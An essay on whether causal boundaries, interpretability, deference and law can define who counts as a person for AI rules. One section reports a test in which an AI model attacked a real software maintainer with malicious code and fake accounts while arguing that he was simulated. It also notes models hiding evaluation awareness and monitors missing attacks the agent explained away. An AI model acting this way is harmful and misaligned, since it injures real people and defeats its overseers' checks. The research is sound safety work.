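A human body, an emulation on a server and a company are physically very different, but each has an inside that most outside events affect only through a few channels. Some researchers hope to build a rule for AI from this pattern. A being to protect would be a system with such a boundary, and a violation would be an effect that crosses the boundary outside its normal channels. An AI that predicts the world well has to represent causes and effects in some form, so these definitions might still apply after a change of world model that made "person" meaningless.

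### Markov blankets

The basic tool comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. This one describes a woman in a noisy café:

noise → ears → brain → voice → waiter

sore throat → voice

A node's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "brain" is therefore ears, voice and sore throat. The sore throat belongs to it because, if the woman speaks quietly, learning that her throat hurts makes it less likely that she meant to whisper. Once you know the state of all three, the noise and the waiter's reaction tell you nothing more about her brain. If z is the inside, b the blanket and s everything else, then

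p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b).

### Critch's directed boundaries

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, added a direction to the blanket. He divides the state of the whole world at each time step into four parts:

- V, the interior, which he calls the viscera. For a person this includes the brain.
- A, the active boundary: the features that the interior mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
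- P, the passive boundary: the features that the environment mainly controls, such as what the eyes register.
- E, the environment, which is everything else.

These parts needn't be separate regions of space. For an emulation, P could be the data arriving at its simulated eyes. Followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston make nearly the same division, for example in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024).

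With a perfect boundary, the environment never affects V or A directly, and the interior never affects P or E directly. Real boundaries leak. Critch measures the leaks by conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the number of bits that Y would tell you about X if you already knew Z:

Infiltration = Agg I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Agg I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

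Agg is some way of combining the time steps, such as an average or a maximum.

Critch also requires the system to make decisions that maintain this arrangement. A decision rule, in his sense, predicts the next V and A from the current V, A and P, without using E. The system survives as long as such a rule continues to describe it fairly well. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher, doubted that a boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part. Critch suggested assigning each feature according to how much each side controls it, but Garrabrant replied that some parts would still seem to be controlled by both sides or neither.

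### A recommendation and an implant

Suppose Maya can't decide between tea and coffee. In one case, a friend tosses a fair coin and recommends whichever drink it picks, and Maya always follows his advice. In the other, someone has put an implant in her brain that makes her want whichever drink the coin picks, without her seeing or hearing anything. E contains the coin's result, P is what her ears register, V is the drink her brain prefers and A is her order to the waiter. At the step when her preference changes, the two cases compare as follows:

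| | Recommendation | Implant |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the coin's result | E → P → V | E → V |
| Uncertainty about the new V, given the old V, A and P | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty if you also know E | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Infiltration | 0 bits | 1 bit |

One bit reaches Maya's brain in both cases, but only the implant bypasses her senses. An important strength of the measure is that it can distinguish the two cases without a definition of "person", "advice" or "brain damage".

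With a two-headed coin, the implant's measured infiltration falls to zero because the result is certain and so carries no information, yet the implant still overrides Maya's preference. Bits don't measure severity either, since a coin that decides whether the implant stops her breathing also scores one bit. The score also depends heavily on the choice of Agg. If each step lasts a second and Agg is an average over eighty years, the implant scores less than a billionth of a bit.

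A bullet is a harder case because it passes through the skin before it reaches any organ. It infiltrates if it still counts as part of the environment while it is inside the body. But if P includes everything at the body's surface, the bullet's infiltration is zero, as it is for a friend's advice. Getting the right answer requires limiting P to ordinary sensation, which takes some knowledge of how human beings normally work.

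### Davidad's minimal morality

The software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wanted to use such boundaries in the plan for powerful AI he set out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). An isolated AI would produce plans for limited tasks, and people would use only those that verifiably met certain safety criteria. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes, is that there is a set of human-understandable features that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and that doing so would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. The main features would be violations of human boundaries. Nobody would have to specify the rest of ethics, and the AI wouldn't have to care about people. He hoped the criterion would work even with what he called "alien and shifting predictive ontologies".

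A reader of the compilation replied by describing a catastrophe that crosses no boundary. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. In Lakin and davidad's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad agrees that boundaries aren't enough and that designers would have to add a manageable list of other requirements, such as clean air and water. The hope therefore depends on that list staying manageable. Another defence is that an AI that had promised to support people would be robbing them if it stopped, but this relies on the concepts of promise and theft, which the boundary was supposed to replace.

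Davidad also gave a more careful account of what it means to pierce a boundary, in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. Imagine an abstract model of a person in which the world affects them only through the usual channels. An act pierces the boundary if it makes that model's predictions worse, compared with a model that allows direct crossings. This is an improvement on infiltration, because the implant with the two-headed coin would presumably count. A reader had asked about seven cases, and davidad answered them:

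| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
| Giving them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade they will accept because of an ad they just saw | Definitely not |
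| Showing them the ad | Maybe |

The concrete counts because people can normally walk out of their houses, so a model of normal behaviour would fail. Davidad added that more concrete around someone already effectively imprisoned would cause no further error. By that reasoning, the rule would protect a prisoner's remaining freedom less than a free person's. Davidad also called advertising a weak point. One remedy he suggested was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans at all, though few people would want an AI that limited.

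One critic suspected that any precise definition of a membrane would either allow some easy way to torture or destroy its owner, or forbid so much that people would violate it constantly. Another gave an example in which Bob hurts Steve without anything entering Steve's membrane, by secretly creating and tormenting minds that Steve cares about. The rule could still forbid this by protecting those minds too, but that would require recognising them as beings that count.

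### Viruses, surgery and cancer

Cells take in nutrients, but their own machinery also lets in many viruses. A reader in the same discussion couldn't explain why the virus violates the boundary and the nutrient doesn't without mentioning what the cell prefers. Critch's decision rule gives a partial answer. The nutrient keeps the cell working as before, whereas the virus takes it over, so the old rule no longer predicts what the cell does. This answer depends mostly on the rule and little on the boundary. It also makes violation a matter of degree. Another reader asked how much ethanol one may feed somebody, and a glass of wine changes a person's behaviour slightly for an evening.

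A rule against crossing a person's boundary needs an account of consent if it is to allow surgery. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey opens it following its own decision rule. By analogy, a patient who decides to have an operation would permit the surgeon to cut. But a man who hands his wallet to a mugger is also following his decision rule, which includes giving up money to stay alive. The account would have to separate free choices from choices made under threat, and causal structure alone doesn't obviously do that.

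Davidad uses surgery to explain why he wants "boundary protocols". Without them, an overzealous AI might protect the patient's skin from the surgeon, and the patient couldn't stop it. He credits the idea to Critch but didn't see how to work out the mathematics. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) distinguishes acts that damage a boundary from acts that destroy a being's capacity to govern itself. This distinction separates surgery from murder, but it doesn't separate an operation the patient wanted from an equally successful one the patient had refused.

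Cancer starts inside a person's boundary. According to an explanation of davidad's plan in the compilation, the AI could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably couldn't be used to stop them dying of cancer, because treating them would mean crossing their boundaries. This is roughly the right result for a rights constraint, because a tumour violates nobody's rights and a doctor needs permission to remove it.

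### Which boundaries belong to persons

Many things have boundaries. Lakin's *Boundaries / Membranes* (2023) lists examples from Critch, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, a firewall and a national border. A corporation has one too, since orders and payments reach it through authorised staff. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out that even a rock has a fairly clear boundary. An AI that protected all of these equally couldn't wash hands or quarry stone. DeepMind's (2022) definition of an agent, under which agents adapt when their actions start to have different effects, could exclude rocks, but it would still include corporations and perhaps bacteria.

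Davidad accepts that he mainly means the boundaries of beings that matter morally, above all humans, and he expects people to help identify those boundaries in the AI's world model. So the causal definition still requires a moral choice about what counts as a "person", but people make it by picking out some boundaries from many instead of writing a definition.

Counting persons is also difficult. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It groups variables that share information, tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks less than a small amount ε, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. In simulations with very simple agents, the program merged any that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged agents that behaved identically, much as it would merge separate solar panels that respond to the sun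 in the same way.

Two copies of Ada would probably count as one agent by this method if they shared a memory, or if they ran in perfect step without any connection. Deleting one of the unconnected copies would then remove no agent, which contradicts Bostrom and Shulman's view that two identical runs contain twice the experience. People can also interact heavily. Whether a married couple who share a home and a bank account count as two agents might depend on ε.

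A search for compact objects can miss an AI whose parts are spread over many machines and may depend on human operators. If the data leave out a common cause, such as the weights that a thousand instances share, the program may draw the boundaries wrongly. The program doesn't yet find agents in real-world data.

### The bicycle in the street

Maya leaves her bicycle in the street and goes into a shop. The bicycle is outside both her skin and her fence. A stranger who rides off on it sends nothing into her body or brain, so infiltration is zero.

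Some theorists would let the boundary expand. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* argues that a mind's boundary sometimes takes in objects in the environment, and *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) makes a similar point about technology. But if the bicycle is within Maya's boundary while she rides it, it leaves when she gets off and enters the thief's when he gets on. A boundary that follows control would transfer the bicycle to whoever was using it.

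Ownership is a social relation that depends on records and acceptance, so property boundaries vary with law and custom, as a reader of Lakin and davidad's discussion pointed out. One could program these boundaries in from the law, but Critch warns that by a boundary he doesn't just mean a social norm. The approach was attractive because its boundaries were independent of human conventions, and a boundary taken from a land register loses that independence.

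### Boundaries that move

Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents an objection he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the variables of a causal graph describe small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper will jump left or right depending on what it hears. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, so it has to surround either one landing place or both. If it surrounds one, the grasshopper may land outside it, and if it surrounds both, it always contains some empty grass. The blanket can't be chosen after the grasshopper jumps, because it has to be defined before the values of the variables are known. A model could instead have a node for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but building that model requires identifying the grasshopper first.

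John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes the two sides independent, including "the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is". Demski later noted that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. But he also pointed out that a blanket defined apart from the causal graph may not have inputs and outputs, which is a problem for Critch's active and passive boundaries because they depend on causal direction. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of his proposal lacks a way to represent where the agent is.

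*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small element as object, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. An element must belong to the boundary before it can pass from object to environment. The algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse even though the burning material keeps changing. This helps address the objection in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) that no stable Markov blanket fits organisms, because they constantly destroy and rebuild their boundaries.

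The results are less encouraging for counting persons. Beck and Ramstead simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, and the algorithm often found one of two solutions. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on. In the other, the ball that swings out on one side is the object and the ball on the other side is part of the environment. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster of particles, the algorithm gave the loose early nucleus and the tight later one different labels, as if they were two objects. A person changes at least as much between infancy and old age, so the algorithm might also label one person as two objects.

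Beck and Ramstead also count two systems as the same type of object if their boundaries behave alike in the same environment, whatever happens inside them. A faithful emulation of a human in a suitable robot body would therefore be the same type of object as the original, but so would a perfect imitation that felt nothing.

Other recent proposals make boundaries even more flexible. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a strength between 0 and 1 at each point in space. A prohibition would then need a cut-off, as it did for the corridor cell that half matched the old one. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) proposes robots that keep re-measuring their blankets, so that two robots approaching the same corridor take account of each other. That seems useful for avoiding collisions, but people's rights shouldn't change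 whenever they meet.

### Whether a blanket is in the model or in the world

Friston's free energy principle treats living things as systems that maintain themselves by minimising surprise, and it uses Markov blankets to mark where each one ends. A Markov blanket was originally a tool for reasoning about a model. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that Friston's followers often treat it as a physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings, although the mathematics of the model doesn't show that it is one.

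The café graph shows the difference. If the modeller leaves out the sore throat, the blanket of "brain" shrinks to ears and voice, even though nothing about the woman has changed. Menary and Gillett (2022) go further in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, arguing that neither kind of blanket is enough to settle where a mind ends.

Proponents can accept much of this. A general theory of agents can allow an agent more than one boundary, and further assumptions needn't be arbitrary. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, welcomes several shifting boundaries for an organism because he thinks minds extend into bodies and tools. Beck and Ramstead choose among the enormous number of possible divisions by looking for the simplest description of the whole system, and they don't claim that the resulting labels have metaphysical significance.

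An AI applies its rules within its own model, so a blanket that exists only in a model could still be useful if it appeared in about the same place in every good model. But the simplest description for predicting a crowd may treat it as a single object, and the rule has to protect the people in it. Specialists can also struggle to agree on the terms. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries where conversations kept stalling because participants gave different meanings to basic words such as "system" and "dynamics".

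### Harm, privacy and what remains

The approach works best for emulations, where everyday ideas about bodies fail. A message to Ada reaches her through P, while editing her memory file changes V directly, and this distinction doesn't depend on skin or a skull. Copying her file without her knowledge is exfiltration, because the state of her mind reaches the outside world without any action by her. A rule against taking property could easily fail to cover this, as could *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), which defines violations as infiltration only. A rule for emulations would need to measure both infiltration and exfiltration.

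Causal terms could therefore express much of the rule against harming persons, at least where harm means direct interference with a body or mind, and they could add a right to mental privacy. They don't determine who counts as a person or how many persons there are. Consent would need boundary protocols that nobody has yet formalised, and human law would have to define ownership.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme that Davidad launched and now advises, has moved towards problems with clearer specifications. It is developing tools for proving that software and other systems behave correctly, with cybersecurity as its first focus. The programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), gives an example of a specification, which is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. A proof could show that a system stays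 below the limit, but people would still have to define the harmful outcome.

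## Finding human concepts inside an AI, or deferring to people

Engineers may not have to define "person" or "theft". An AI trained on human writing has probably learned some version of both concepts, so engineers could look for those concepts inside it and attach the rules to them. Or they could leave unclear cases to people by having the AI ask questions, follow the law, or work under a written constitution that lists unresolved issues.

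### Predictors and reporters

An AI may have information that its makers can't easily get out of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that runs the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted video, and the AI carries out plans whose results look good to them. One such plan might let a robber swap the diamond for a perfect fake. The predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict the outcome, but the video shows only what looks like the diamond on its pedestal.

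The obvious remedy is to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Engineers can train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

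| Case | Video shows | Human answer used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

Training scores the reporter only on cases like the first two, where both reporters get full marks, so the scores don't favor the honest one. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people label 1% of the training cases wrongly, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator answers correctly and scores 99%.

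Researchers have proposed breaking the tie by rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because a human simulator makes little use of what the predictor knows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. The reporter could treat the internal state as a random number, use it to pick any situation that fits the video, and describe that situation. Its answers would then change with the internal state but reveal nothing about the diamond.

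According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty is learning how to map an AI's model of the world to a human's, a problem closely related to ontology identification. A demolition AI faces this difficulty when asked, "Is anyone in the building?" If the cameras showed nobody, a human simulator would answer no, even if the predictor had worked out that a man was asleep behind a partition. A direct translator would report him. Neither has been taught how to answer when there is an emulation on a server in the basement. The direct translator needs a variable in the human's model to translate into, and people may not have one for that case. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose questions that aren't philosophically difficult, so even a complete solution to their problem would leave the question about the emulation open.

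### Natural abstractions and the inside of language models

Finding the concept of a person inside an AI would be easier if every capable AI had to learn it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has championed, is roughly that minds learning to predict our world should arrive at similar high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise how the world is organised. Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem that gives conditions under which a variable in one agent's model must also appear in another's.

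"Person" seems a good candidate for a natural summary, at least for ordinary people. It is hard to predict what happens on a street without treating each human body as a unit with its own memories and plans. But the hypothesis is much less informative about copies and merged minds. A summary is natural because it fits things that exist, and no uploads exist yet. Two AIs could share a concept that covers every human now alive and still apply it differently to the first upload.

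If language models do share our concepts, researchers who look inside them should find those concepts, and different teams should find the same ones. The early evidence was mixed. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers learned in 2023 to match combinations of neurons with concepts. In a very simple network of 512 neurons, one combination seemed to represent God. But by 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same AI were getting different results, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no connection to religion. Such vagueness would ruin a prohibition that relied on a "person" feature. The rule would be too broad if the feature also responded to statues, and too narrow if it did not respond to a person who appeared only as a row in a spreadsheet.

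A more recent result is much more encouraging. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argues that individual neurons are far tidier than most researchers believed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid and in some ways overstated contribution, and notes that interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic than people outside the field. The 90% estimate describes how orderly the network is, not how closely its concepts match human ones. A neuron with a single job could match the human concept of "person" in nearly every sentence ever written and still differ from it when applied to an uploaded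 mind.

Another technique turns a model's internal states into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives a list of numbers recorded from inside the model and writes a description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions grew more informative during training. They captured user traits implied by the context, such as occupation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

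Unlike training a reporter on human answers, this method doesn't reward guesses about what a person would believe, because no person grades the descriptions. It doesn't reward truth or clarity either, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, because any wording will do if the second copy can recover the numbers from it. The method would also have to describe a concept that has no human name with the nearest English phrase, and a reader might never notice the difference.

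The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both adopted more modest goals. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, and now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that put internal activity into words, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

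Auditors can therefore already use these tools to learn something useful about how a model represents its situation. Tying a prohibition to an internal concept requires more from the tools. If engineers reward an AI for finishing tasks without activating its "person" feature, the training might teach it to avoid harming people, or it might teach it to represent people in a way the feature doesn't capture.

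### Whether clear examples can settle unclear cases

Even if the tools worked perfectly, there is an argument against hoping to show the AI many clear cases and let it work out the rest. The argument starts from the assumption that this can be done, by a method that takes a finite set of clear cases and produces a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set.

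1. Train a reporter on the clear cases.
2. Take a new case where it answers "yes", which must be correct, and add this case to the set.
3. Train a new reporter on the larger set, which yields at least one further case.
4. Repeat until no cases are left.

A method that could eventually settle every question from a few thousand easy examples would also settle questions that seem to depend on what people value. It is hard to see where the method would get its information about values, since the examples are all plain facts. This doesn't prove that such a method is impossible, but it suggests that anyone who promises one is promising too much.

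The natural reply is that the process may stop early. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" has no true answer once someone has ground the diamond to dust, and a sensible reporter would label that case ambiguous. An AI could still do a lot of good with such a reporter, because it could steer towards futures in which clearly nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding which arrangements of molecules are persons.

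This reply works only if the reporter can recognise where the clear cases end, and an example suggests that this is difficult. A robot surgeon finds a plan that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule, with every organ still working. The owner, who has never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules, asks whether the dog is healthy, and by every test he knows, it is. The dog then starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring the diamond in the vault would have mattered to nobody, and neither would turning the dog to face the other way. To tell which changes go too far, the surgeon has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds.

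The guarantees are also stricter than engineers could deliver. If each round had a 99.9% chance of adding only correct answers, the chance that 1,000 rounds in a row did so would be about 37%.

The difficulty is even simpler with "person". A training set could contrast human beings with rocks and chairs, and both "living human organism" and "being with a human mind" would fit it perfectly. Another million photographs of human beings would fit both just as well. Only a ruling on whether an emulation of a human mind is a person could separate them. Examples can extend a concept to cases that people can't see, such as the man behind the partition, but not to cases that people haven't decided.

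A language model learns from much more than labelled examples. Its training data includes philosophy, court judgments and novels about uploads, so it could probably predict fairly well what people would say about an emulation if they thought about it. But people disagree, so somebody has to choose whose reflections the model should predict and how to combine them.

### Having a concept and obeying it

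An AI can also have a good concept of a person and ignore it. The best evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. The model had referred to the people it was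 attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. On long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary from just before the attack, for example that the maintainer was a real human with no link to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model carry on, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

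After about four additions of information, the model's responses usually said that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet the model carried out the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A direct order restrained it far better than this information did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

There are at least two possible explanations. The concept may have played no part while the model was working. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. Or the task may have distorted how the models applied the concept. When the researchers asked the models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly bad argument, all favouring the answer that he was simulated.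 Mythos 5 used them most. It argued, for instance, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". It is the more troubling possibility for a rights constraint, because an AI that persuades itself that its victim is not a person can still believe it has kept the rule.

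The evidence has some weak points. The follow-up tests were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, and the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons for that reason. Six of the other seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. All the tests were also hacking exercises, which may encourage a model to treat whatever it encounters as part of the exercise.

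In a larger test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's newer models did this far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer models' suspicion.

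### Asking people, and knowing whom to ask

An explicit order worked better than a concept, but having the AI ask for an order whenever it is unsure requires it to notice that it is unsure. An agent with a job to finish has an incentive to treat a doubtful case as a clear one. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that it ought to weigh the risk of harming real people, investigated further, and eventually decided that the maintainer was simulated.

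Designers could therefore let a separate model with no task to finish decide when to ask. Even a fresh copy of the same model might do, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer to a direct question. But it would need the facts, not just the agent's account of them. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the monitor would probably have missed the attack because the agent had explained it away with bad reasoning. A second opinion would not have been enough in AISI's case either, because Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer only after the researchers had added several facts to the record.

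An AI that defers to people still has to give them the relevant facts honestly. If it describes a paused emulation as "an inactive file of 200 terabytes", they will tell it to free the space.

A deeper worry, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is that when its world model changes, the AI can also lose track of the people it should ask, and it then can't ask them for help. Identifying those people by something outside the model, such as a keyboard or a secret digital key, doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would then defer to whoever held the key, or might take the key itself.

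The best answer to the regress is that an AI has to identify only a few people to ask a question, and they can be the clearest cases, whereas to obey a ban on harming persons it has to classify every being it meets. It can also find those few people before it gives up the old model. If it runs the old and new models side by side, the old one still identifies Maya, her voice and her office, so the AI can ask her whether the thing the new model has marked as "Maya" is really her. It can then delete the old model only after she and several others have agreed. This turns an apparently endless regress into a practical task of checking the new model before deleting the old one, though it wouldn't help if the old model had already stopped working or if the AI changed its representations every few minutes.

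### Copies who claim to be the people to ask

Even when a rule names the people an AI must defer to, copying can make it unclear who they are. Suppose an AI may not act on a being whose status is in doubt unless three of five named people agree, and one of the five is Ada, the emulation. Somebody steals her file and starts ten more instances, each of whom sincerely says that she is Ada. If the AI counts them all, the Adas can approve anything by themselves. The AI can't use a password to tell them apart, because each remembers it.

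One solution is for the AI to require agreement from three of the five original people, and to count Ada as agreeing only if every running copy of her agrees. Extra copies could then make approval harder to get, but never easier. However, a thief with one hostile copy could stop Ada from ever approving anything again, so her objections would have to lapse after some time unless the other four upheld them.

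It may be better still to treat "the people to ask" as an office, with rules for appointment and removal. The AI would then consult whichever instance holds the office, without having to decide which of them is Ada. Similarly, a bank can tell who may sign a company's cheques without a theory of personal identity, because the directors have appointed someone. The rules for the office have to be in place before anyone makes the copies. They also have to keep the AI from choosing the officeholders, since an AI that could appoint its own supervisors could easily get their consent.

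### Following a law that says nothing

A panel of people can't answer a question about every program that might be a person. Law can handle many cases more easily because one decision covers all similar ones, and people can change that decision when they change their minds. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high. They pointed out that current models can read ordinary legal language, so nobody has to translate statutes into code.

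*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* defends the related view that an AI should follow its written rules exactly where they are clear, and elsewhere follow their spirit in a way that people would find reasonable. On this view, the AI should judge what is reasonable by imagining what a jury of ordinary citizens would accept, rather than by relying on the judgement of ethicists. It should appeal to higher values only where the rules have gaps.

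An imagined jury is close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it is used for a different kind of question. Whether there is a man behind the partition is a matter of fact, and an AI deceives onlookers if it reports what they would believe. But people have to decide whether an emulation ought to count as a person, so the AI should be looking for their judgement. A good arrangement would give the jury a direct translator's report of what is happening and let the jury decide what the AI may do about it.

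Juries can be badly wrong about who counts as a person. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* admits that its standard rules out an AI version of the American abolitionist John Brown, because most people of his day didn't share his views. It accepts this as a consequence of leaving it to humans to write the rules and to break them. That is a serious drawback here, because the worst past mistakes about personhood were refusals to see someone as a person. But an AI that overrode the law whenever it thought it had found an unrecognised person could be mistaken, and Mythos 5's bad arguments give little reason to trust its judgement.

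The law often won't cover a new kind of being. Courts usually treat whatever the law doesn't forbid as allowed, which is a sound principle for people, who want to be free to live as they like. But no statute mentions emulations, so under this principle a law-abiding AI could delete one as freely as it deletes a spreadsheet. The simplest fix is a rule that, where the law hasn't addressed a kind of being, the AI may take reversible actions but must ask before taking irreversible ones. It could pause an emulation, but would have to ask before erasing it. Parliament's Act on digital assets uses a similar default for property.

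A written constitution for an AI can deliberately leave the same questions open. For example, a developer might state that nobody yet knows whether models like this one are moral persons, and that the model shouldn't assume an answer. This is honest, but the model may have to act before the question is settled, such as when a user asks it to shut down a thousand agents. The constitution therefore needs an interim rule, and it needs to say who may settle the question and how. A clever reader might also exploit an open question. The logician Kurt Gödel is said to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would have allowed a dictatorship, and *Six Thoughts* expresses the hope that AIs will be able to spot such a loophole and be reasonable enough not to use it.

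### The price of caution

If the AI must act before people decide, it could treat every being whose status is in doubt as a person. How much harm that does depends on the right in question. In the AISI incident, caution would have done little harm, because an AI that treated a possibly simulated maintainer as real would only have failed a hacking exercise.

Refraining from deletion is a greater burden. Suppose a company starts a million instances a day, and each leaves behind a one-gigabyte record of its state. Storing them all would take a million gigabytes on the first day and 365 million by the end of the year, and the total would keep growing. Providing aid and votes is the greatest burden, because a doubtful claimant can receive them only if somebody who certainly has a claim gets less. A criminal could also exploit this caution by filling a server with a thousand possible minds to deter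 an AI from shutting it down.

A sensible policy would therefore treat different rights differently. It would fully protect beings whose personhood is in doubt from attack and torment, store them for a period instead of deleting them, and withhold votes and scarce aid until people decided their status. The police could still pause the criminal's server. Some beings who are persons would go without help in the meantime, which would be a serious injustice if the decision took decades. But people could at least partly compensate them later for the votes or money they missed, which would be impossible if an AI had erased them.

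Others would prefer to prevent the doubtful cases from arising. In a reply to a critic quoted in *Open Thread 462*, Erik Hoel of Bicameral says he wants engineers to build AI without the mechanisms that popular theories associate with consciousness. He concedes that leaving out what one theory requires might not be enough, so he would combine several measures. The Center for AI Safety has published a more sweeping proposal to remove whatever might give an AI grounds to claim rights. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz calls that a terrible mistake that would damage the systems' abilities and alignment and set them against us. He thinks people who don't want AIs with a claim to rights should consider not building them.

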